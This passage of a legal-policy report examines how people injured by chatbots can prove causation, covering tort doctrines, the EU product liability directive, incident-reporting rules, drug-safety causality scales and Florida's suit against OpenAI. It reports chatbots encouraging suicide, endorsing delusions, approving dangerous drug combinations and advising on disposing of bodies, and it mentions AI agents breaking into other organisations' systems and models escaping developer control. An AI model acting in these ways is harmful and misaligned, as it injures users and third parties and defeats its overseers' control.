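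If courts applied proportional damages to everyone, claimants with stronger cases would recover less. Someone with a 70% probability of causation would recover 70% of their damages, instead of the full amount they recover under the ordinary rule. Courts could avoid this by using proportional damages only when the probability is below 50%, but the company would then pay too much overall.

### Should the claimant have to prove carelessness?

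Gabriel Weil thinks many claims against AI developers will fail however lenient the courts are. His 2024 summary of the argument, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, explains that a negligence claimant must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects courts to ask AI companies only whether they followed established safety practices, so an injured person gets nothing if no such practice would have prevented the response.

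Weil would therefore make developers strictly liable for some harms, which means liable without proof of carelessness. Nobody would then need to compare the 3% model with the 2% model, and all 300 people who received the harmful response could recover damages if it injured them. They would still have to prove what the chatbot wrote, even if the log is missing, and that acting on it caused their injury.

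Ramakrishnan replies that Weil overlooks how judges tend to relax ordinary proof when it would defeat a whole category of deserving claimants, as they did for DES and asbestos. He also proposes a malfunction doctrine, based on one that many states use for defective products. If a model does something clearly wrong, such as encouraging a user's suicide or endorsing a psychotic user's false beliefs, the claimant could reach the jury without any other evidence that the developer was careless. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it took reasonable care. Courts could define a malfunction as conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or as behavior that violates a clear expectation of safety.

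The malfunction doctrine would spare claimants the search for expert witnesses, many of whom have worked for AI companies or depend on them for access to models. But it makes only carelessness easier to prove. Ramakrishnan relies on judges to be lenient about proof that the carelessness led to the response. Without a log, the claimant may also be unable to show that a malfunction occurred.

The best objection in support of Weil's position is that courts are usually lenient about proof when there is strong evidence of fault, which many claimants lack. A company that ran every standard test and still released a model with a 3% error rate seems less clearly at fault than the captain who left a man in the sea. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, adds that strict liability is easier to apply because courts don't have to decide what reasonable care requires in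 a highly technical field.

Ramakrishnan's best objection is that strict liability could make causation harder to prove. Judges who hear less about a company's misconduct may be less willing to overlook gaps in the evidence, although he admits this is speculative. He also warns that strict liability gives companies more reason to avoid creating evidence of harm. Good test records can help a company defend against a negligence claim by showing that it was careful, but they lose most of that benefit under strict liability.

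Weil has the better argument when the fault made only a small difference, as with the 3% and 2% models. Leniency would then hold a company liable for negligence even though its negligence probably did not cause the injury. Strict liability would also make the company pay, but without attributing the injury to negligence. Ramakrishnan's approach works better when the fault is obvious and serious but nobody can measure its effect.

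In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026), law professor Mark Geistfeld warns against treating every failure as a malfunction. He points out that a developer who programs a filter to block harmful content intends it to block all such content, so every failure departs from the intended design, however careful the developer was. He calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures. He would ask instead whether the product was more dangerous than consumers expected after an adequate warning. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine partly avoids the problem because it covers only clear failures and lets the company argue that it was careful.

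#### Companies that did not test

In 1997, Margaret Berger, a scholar of evidence law, proposed a more radical rule, under which a company that failed to develop and share important information about a product's risks could be liable without proof of general causation. She argued that a company has little reason to look for dangers if claimants cannot win without the research it declined to do. Ramakrishnan quotes her explanation that a company may decide "it is not in the corporation's best interest to test and disclose".

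The proposal suits chatbots in one respect. Companies hold the conversation logs that researchers would need to find out whether chatbots worsen delusions, and the hospital studies published so far cannot answer that question. However, the proposal could also make companies pay for harm they did not cause. Makers of silicone breast implants did too little testing before selling them, but later studies found no link to the connective-tissue diseases that many women blamed on the implants. Similarly, many of the ChatGPT users who show signs of psychosis or mania would have been ill even if they had never used it.

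A rebuttable presumption would be a fairer penalty. If a company ignored a serious warning sign, the court could presume that its product can cause the injury until the company produces a sound study showing otherwise. This would give the company a reason to do the research, but the claimant would still have to prove specific causation.

#### Bills in the United States

California already shifts part of the burden in product cases. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the company must prove the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The claimant still has to prove causation, and OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product.

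A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would settle that dispute by classifying AI systems as products and creating a federal right to sue, according to AI Standard of Care's *AI Product Liability*. Senators introduced the bill in September 2025, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Classifying a chatbot as a product would not by itself relieve plaintiffs of proving causation.

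Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, introduced in 2025. Under the bill, an injured third party would have to show that the AI's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could have foreseen that conduct. The developer would then be liable even if it had been careful. Weil presents the bill as protecting innocent outsiders, such as people whose identities an AI agent steals, so it may do little for users hurt by their own conversations with an AI.

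The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, has published model bills for states to copy. It argues that claimants cannot prove carelessness or a defect when the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories. One bill would impose strict liability. Another would treat the most advanced models as products and make the adequacy of testing before release a factor in deciding whether they are defective.

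### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and goes further than any of the American doctrines. The claimant does not have to prove fault. Software counts as a product even if people use it only through the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, as does a company that puts its own brand on someone else's model. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, but not purely financial loss, such as money an AI agent loses for its user (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026).

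Under these rules, a manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but not if the defect came from a software update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. So a company could not escape liability for an update like the April 2025 version of GPT-4o by showing that the original release was safe.

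The randomness of a model's responses is not a defense either. The European Union explains in the preamble that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so telling users that a chatbot can make mistakes would not be enough.

#### Evidence and presumptions

Article 9 deals with evidence that only the company holds. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose it. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to consider trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the material in an understandable form, which would help with undocumented log fields like those the news organizations encountered in their case against OpenAI.

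Under Article 10, the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several presumptions help.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
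| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The company can rebut all of these presumptions. The last one matters most in countries such as Germany, where courts normally require more than proof that a claim is more likely than not. In the United States, a claimant who shows that causation is likely has often already met the civil standard.

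The presumption about disclosure probably doesn't apply to a company that had already erased a log under its normal schedule, because Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The claimant would have to argue instead that the missing log makes proof excessively difficult. Article 10 mentions technical and scientific complexity "in particular", so other difficulties may also count, but no court has yet decided the point.

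The preamble offers some help when evidence about one user is lost, because it allows a court to find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. Every user of a model version runs the same weights, so a finding in one user's case could help another user. The finding would not automatically extend to a later version.

#### Is a chatbot's response a product or information?

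A company's strongest argument may be that the directive does not apply to what its chatbot writes. The preamble states that information is not a product and gives the content of e-books and media files as examples. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice had already held that inaccurate advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt.

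A chatbot's advice about painkillers differs from the newspaper's advice, though the two look similar on the page, because the chatbot produces its words by running software, while the newspaper only carried words that a person had written. Under the directive, software can cause damage "through its execution". The better reading seems to be that this covers a chatbot's advice, since otherwise the rules on unexpected behavior would do little to help people who use chatbots. As in *Garcia*, the claimant should blame the system that generated the advice and use the words as evidence.

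#### When it applies

The directive covers products that companies place on the EU market after December 8, 2026. The original text used December 9 instead, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still does. Because the old rules cover only products sold before December 9, neither set of rules would have covered products launched on that day. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.

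Chatbot versions already on the market remain under the 1985 rules, which have neither the disclosure duty nor the presumptions. If a company substantially updates an existing chatbot in 2027, lawyers will probably argue about whether it has placed a new product on the market.

The directive works through national laws, which member states must pass by December 9, 2026. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although national judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Countries may not adopt stricter or looser rules unless the directive allows it. For example, they can restrict, for some products, the defense that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

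A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output, which is the link that the man with the painkillers cannot prove. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability legislation in October, and a leading center-right member replied that the AI Act was enough.

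### An erased log and a retired version

Suppose a company releases a chatbot version in California and France in January 2027. In March, a man asks it about his two painkillers and texts his sister that the chatbot said they were safe to take together. He takes both and damages his liver. In April he deletes the conversation, and the company erases its copy within 30 days. In June the company retires the version and deletes the weights. The man doesn't complain until October, when his doctor identifies the cause. The company's old test reports survive. In those tests, the released version gave the harmful response 3% of the time, compared with 2% for a version with safety training that the company carelessly skipped.

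In a California negligence case, the plaintiff first has to prove what the chatbot wrote. If people wrongly report such a response 5% of the time, as assumed earlier, the 3% rate gives a probability of only 36% that the chatbot wrote what he reports. If the text to his sister cuts the chance of a mistaken report to 0.5%, the probability rises to 85%, and the missing log is no longer his main problem.

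He probably can't prove that skipping the training caused the response, because the two rates imply only a 33% chance that the training would have spared him. He could ask the judge to follow *Zuchowicz*, but the company would answer with its 2% figure. *Haft* is unlikely to help, since he deleted the conversation himself and the company had no reason to expect a lawsuit. He is also unlikely to get a one-third award, because California rejects loss of chance.

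In France, assuming its new law is in force, he does not have to prove that the company was careless. The text message and his medical records should make the claim plausible enough for the court to order disclosure of the test reports. He would argue that a product that approves a dangerous drug combination in 3% of such conversations lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Under the directive, the existence of a better version does not prove this by itself.

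If the court agrees that the version was defective, it can presume that the defect caused the liver damage, which is a typical result of this advice. The company no longer has the log that might show the man received a safe answer. It could also argue that a safe enough model would have made the same mistake, but the strength of that argument depends on the standard the court applies. If people are entitled to expect that a chatbot will never approve this combination, a non-defective version would not have harmed him. If an error rate of 2% would have been acceptable, the company can cite the 33% figure again.

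The court could reduce his damages if he was partly at fault, for example for ignoring the label on the packet, but not on the ground that a pharmacist had also failed to warn him. If the company had released the same version in November 2026, he would have to prove the defect and the causal link without the new presumptions.

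## What regulators and accident investigators need to establish

The man who deleted his conversation about two painkillers may be unable to prove in court that the chatbot injured him, but a regulator who hears of his case could still act. A court has to decide whether the company owes him money, while a regulator usually has to decide whether a product is dangerous or whether the company broke a rule. The regulator could settle that from the company's own tests, in which that version of the chatbot approved the combination 3% of the time, without knowing what the man read.

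A regulator's mistakes can also be less serious. Wrongly making a company add a warning about painkillers does little harm, so a regulator can reasonably do so on weak evidence. It should require much stronger evidence before ordering a company to withdraw a chatbot that millions of people find useful.

### How unproved cases add up

Drug regulators use the term "signal" for a possible link between a drug and an injury that is new or poorly documented and deserves investigation. Suppose that ten people report that a chatbot worsened their delusions, and an expert puts the probability of causation at 30% in each case. All ten would lose in court, but if the cases are independent, there is a 97% chance that the chatbot harmed at least one of the ten people (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97).

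That figure depends heavily on the ten cases being independent. If the expert is unsure whether chatbots can worsen delusions at all, then either all ten cases are genuine or none are, and the chance that at least one is genuine is only 30%. A regulator in that position should commission a study before restricting the product.

Regulators often don't know how many people have taken a drug, so they compare reports with other reports:

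proportional reporting ratio = share of reports about this product that describe the injury ÷ share of reports about other products that describe it

If 40 of 200 complaints about one chatbot version describe delusions, compared with 100 of 2,000 about other versions, the shares are 20% and 5%, a ratio of 4. A common rule of thumb treats a ratio of at least 2 as a signal if it is based on at least three cases and passes a statistical test for chance. The ratio is not a relative risk, because it also depends on what people choose to report. If newspapers link GPT-4o to delusions, its users will report more of them. The method also needs every complaint to identify the version. Otherwise, complaints about a version that lasted five days would be mixed in with complaints about other versions.

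### What companies have to report

Regulators can find signs that a model is causing injuries only if they hear about the injuries. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents. These include any malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to a person's health, according to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. After a death, a suspected link is enough and the limit is 10 days.

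The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice published with draft guidance that September, lists early detection of risks as one purpose of the reporting rule. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the Commission considers an indirect link between an AI system and harm enough to require a report, for example when a doctor harms a patient by relying on the system's incorrect medical analysis. A company therefore could not avoid reporting an injury just because someone chose to act on the response, although that choice might defeat a claim for damages.

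A general-purpose chatbot will usually fall outside the high-risk class. The EU has also now adopted the postponement that the Commission proposed in 2025. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the main duties for the listed high-risk uses now start on December 2, 2027. The amendments did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 73. But they did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect until that date.

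Article 55 matters more for chatbots, because it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Latham & Watkins note that the draft guidance does not cover this duty, though companies can use the guidance as a reference. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office alone now supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. ChatGPT is such a system, so OpenAI would answer to one office instead of a different authority in each country.

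A sensible reading of "reasonable likelihood" would require evidence beyond a person's use of a chatbot before their death, such as a conversation in which the chatbot discouraged them from seeking help. Use alone is too low a threshold because about 9 people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, some 81,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect on anyone.

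The American laws on advanced AI are aimed at disasters. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk must also involve specific conduct by the model, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Sixty suicides after separate conversations would not qualify, because they would not be a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but has a shorter reporting deadline.

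| Rule | Causal link | Smallest harm covered | Deadline | Does it cover one user's injury by a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Established or reasonably likely, direct or indirect | One death or serious harm to one person's health | 15 days, or 10 for a death | Only if the system is high-risk |
| EU, Article 55 | Direct or indirect | The same | Without undue delay | Yes, if the harm is serious and the model is among the most powerful |
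| California, SB 53 | Harm resulting from a catastrophic risk, or loss of control that causes injury | More than 50 people, or one if the developer lost control of the model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Almost never |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Almost never |

The phrase "out of control" is meant for systems that escape human oversight. A lawyer might argue that it also covers a model that encourages suicide against its developer's instructions, but that stretches its meaning. In practice, state officials will learn of most chatbot deaths from lawsuits and the press.

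### Grading a case like a drug reaction

Someone has to judge how strong each report is. Drug-safety officials have done this for decades with short checklists. The World Health Organization and its monitoring center in Uppsala, Sweden, use the WHO-UMC categories. A reaction is "certain" if its timing is plausible, nothing else explains it, it changes plausibly when the patient stops the drug, and it is a specific, recognized reaction. If necessary, it must also return when the patient takes the drug again. "Probable" does not require re-exposure. "Possible" allows for another explanation, and "unlikely" means that the timing or another explanation makes the drug an improbable cause. A case is "conditional" while assessors wait for more data, and "unassessable" if they cannot get it.

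The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, assigns points to the answers to similar questions. A causal link is rated definite at 9 points or more, probable at 5 to 8, possible at 1 to 4, and doubtful at 0 or less. The table applies the scale to the man with bromism. The fourth column treats bromide as the suspected drug and the psychosis as the reaction. The last column treats ChatGPT's response as the drug and the poisoning as the reaction, which takes the scale well beyond its intended use.

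| Question | Yes | No | Bromide and psychosis | ChatGPT and poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there conclusive earlier reports? | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Did the reaction follow the exposure? | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the exposure stopped? | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return on re-exposure? | +2 | −1 | Unknown, 0 | Unknown, 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
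| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Unknown, 0 | Unknown, 0 |
| Was there a toxic level in the body? | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | Unknown, 0 | Unknown, 0 |
| Had the patient reacted to it before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | | 5, probable | 2, possible |

The medical link is well supported. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* notes that bromide may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century. The man's tests for alcohol and illegal drugs were normal. He improved over three weeks in the hospital. He took an antipsychotic for part of that time, but was still well without it two weeks after discharge. He was also short of vitamin B12, which can cause psychosis, so the table counts this as another possible cause. An assessor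 who dismissed that explanation would score the case 8, which is still probable.

The link to ChatGPT is much weaker. The man had studied nutrition and was already determined to give up chloride, so he might have found bromide elsewhere. The missing conversation log would be the nearest equivalent of a blood test. If it showed that ChatGPT had recommended bromide for food to a man who had never heard of it, the score would gain a point for the "toxic level" and the −1 for other causes would become +2, raising the total from 2 to 6, or "probable". Under WHO-UMC, the link is "possible" at best, and arguably "conditional" until someone has checked his account for the log.

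The points are a convention, so a score of 6 does not mean 60%. The scale is still useful because it makes an assessor state which evidence is missing.

#### Is a re-run a form of re-exposure?

The doctors' re-run, in which ChatGPT 3.5 mentioned bromide, tested only the model. A positive re-exposure, which is worth two points, requires the same patient to react again. Re-running a model is closer to testing another pill from the same bottle, because it helps to show what the person received but not how they would respond to it.

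An expert can re-run a model thousands of times without hurting anyone, whereas doctors rarely give a patient a second dose of a drug suspected of harming them. If a drug causes no reaction the second time, it loses a point on the Naranjo scale, which rates how likely the drug is to have caused the first reaction. But a single safe response is weak evidence that a model doesn't give dangerous advice, because a model that does so 3% of the time will still respond safely in about 97% of re-runs.

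True re-exposure to a chatbot is often impossible. The man now knows that bromide is poisonous, so showing him the same response again would not recreate his mistake. Re-exposure is also impossible after a suicide. With delusions, it can happen by accident when someone recovers and goes back to the chatbot. If they then became ill again, this would be useful evidence if the log showed that the chatbot had resumed endorsing the delusion before the symptoms returned. But relapse is common in psychotic illness, and people often stop their medication at about the same time, so an assessor would need the pharmacy records too.

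### What an accident investigator would collect

Under international rules, plane crash investigators try to prevent future accidents and do not apportion blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board determines a probable cause and makes recommendations. Litigants cannot use the board's conclusions as evidence in a damages suit, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. Separating the investigation from liability encourages pilots and engineers to speak openly and lets investigators name several causes without deciding who pays for each.

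A similar body for chatbots could investigate why a dangerous response was possible, even if nobody could prove that it caused a particular death. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for this kind of inquiry. The paper is mainly about agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as making purchases, but most of the framework also fits chatbots. It divides the causes of incidents into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page) and cognitive errors (such as misinterpreting a request).

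Three factors may have contributed to the injury in the bromide case. Training may have favored quick answers over follow-up questions. The man may not have mentioned that he was thinking about food, and the model may then have treated his question as one about chemistry. A court would ask which of these was the company's fault, while an investigator could recommend a change for each.

Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and to give investigators access to the system on request. A chatbot investigator would need several more things:

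- The injured person's side of the events, including medical records, purchases and interviews with people who saw them that week.
- A frozen copy of the version, so that an expert can re-run it under a plan fixed in advance.
- The company's earlier complaints and test results, with the dates on which staff saw them.
- Near misses, meaning conversations in which other users received the same response and came to no harm.

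Near misses seldom matter much in court, but investigators can learn from them where a safeguard would help. If 200 users received the suggestion about bromide and two bought some, 1% acted on it. If most of the other 198 stopped because they saw a warning on a seller's website, the chatbot should probably give that warning itself.

Preserving the evidence can conflict with fixing the fault. Until a provider has informed the authorities, Article 73 of the EU AI Act forbids it to alter a high-risk system during its investigation in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. But a company that discovers its chatbot is endorsing suicide should not leave it running. It can preserve the evidence and still fix the fault by saving a copy of the faulty version before repairing the public one.

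The aviation model has drawbacks. Airlines and manufacturers take part in the board's investigations because they have the expertise. AI companies would have to do the same, and taking part gives a company a chance to influence the findings. Families might also resent an inquiry whose conclusions they could not use in court. A chatbot inquiry should at least give them the factual record, since the log is often the evidence they lack.

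### Florida's actions against OpenAI

Florida is trying two ways to hold a chatbot company responsible, and neither requires the state to prove an injury in quite the same way a bereaved family must.

In April 2026 Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors read the chat logs of Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of the Florida State University shooting. Attorney General James Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). Under Florida law, anyone who aids or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it.

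An accomplice can generally be guilty even if the crime would have happened without the help, so prosecutors may not have to show that Ikner needed ChatGPT to plan the attack. But they would normally have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the accomplice intended to assist the crime. ChatGPT is not a legal person, so they would need to show that OpenAI or its staff had that intent. In the widow's suit, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, Law360 reported. That would be a stronger defense against a charge of being an accomplice than against a claim of carelessness.

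The state's subpoena covers OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, the dates those policies changed, and lists of managers and employees. The published list of requested items does not include the model's weights, hidden instructions or safety tests, which an accident investigator would want first.

On June 1, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) lists ten counts, four of them under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Under the test in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer and leave that person worse off. The state could meet that test with OpenAI's advertisements and evidence of how ChatGPT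 usually performs, without reconstructing anyone's conversation.

In an injury suit, random variation in a model's answers makes it harder to prove what a patient read, but it helps the state in a deception case. The state cites an extreme example from the experiment by Bean and colleagues, in which two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. This is evidence that the product is less reliable than its maker claims, although the small differences in wording may also have contributed to the different advice.

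The penalty is up to $10,000 for each willful violation, which includes violations the company should have known about. The total would depend on what counts as one violation. A hundred misleading advertisements would cost at most $1 million, while a million misled users could cost $10 billion.

The other counts include negligence, product liability and public nuisance. The state has to prove causation to win the damages it seeks for negligence and product liability. It alleges that OpenAI's carelessness was "the proximate cause and a substantial factor" in harm to Florida and its citizens. The supporting evidence is uneven. The state writes that Adam Raine is not the only person who "might still be alive if it was not for ChatGPT", but "might" falls short of the civil standard of proof. Raine also lived in California, and Sam Nelson, another of the state's examples, was from Texas. The state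 also cites the four-week trial in which heavier ChatGPT users were lonelier, but the researchers had not assigned how much each person used it.

In a Florida double murder case, the state alleges that ChatGPT advised the accused on disposing of bodies. That advice could have helped conceal the crime, but it would have contributed to the deaths only if it made him more willing to kill.

So far, the case has mostly been about which court should hear it. According to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026), OpenAI moved it to federal court because the state had cited a federal children's privacy law, and on July 10 the state asked to have it sent back. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the federal judge found she had no jurisdiction.

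On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and end features that prolong conversations (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The motion relies partly on incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' systems. Those incidents support the request about new models because they suggest that OpenAI has trouble controlling its systems. They are much weaker support for keeping minors off ChatGPT, because that request depends on how the conversations affect them.

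Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed the motion as under deliberation in mid-November. No ruling appears to have followed by early December, and the criminal investigation does not appear to have led to charges against OpenAI.

Uthmeier also wants a new law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots "participate in criminal activity", according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. If participation does not require but-for causation, a company could have to compensate the victims of a crime that would have happened without its chatbot.
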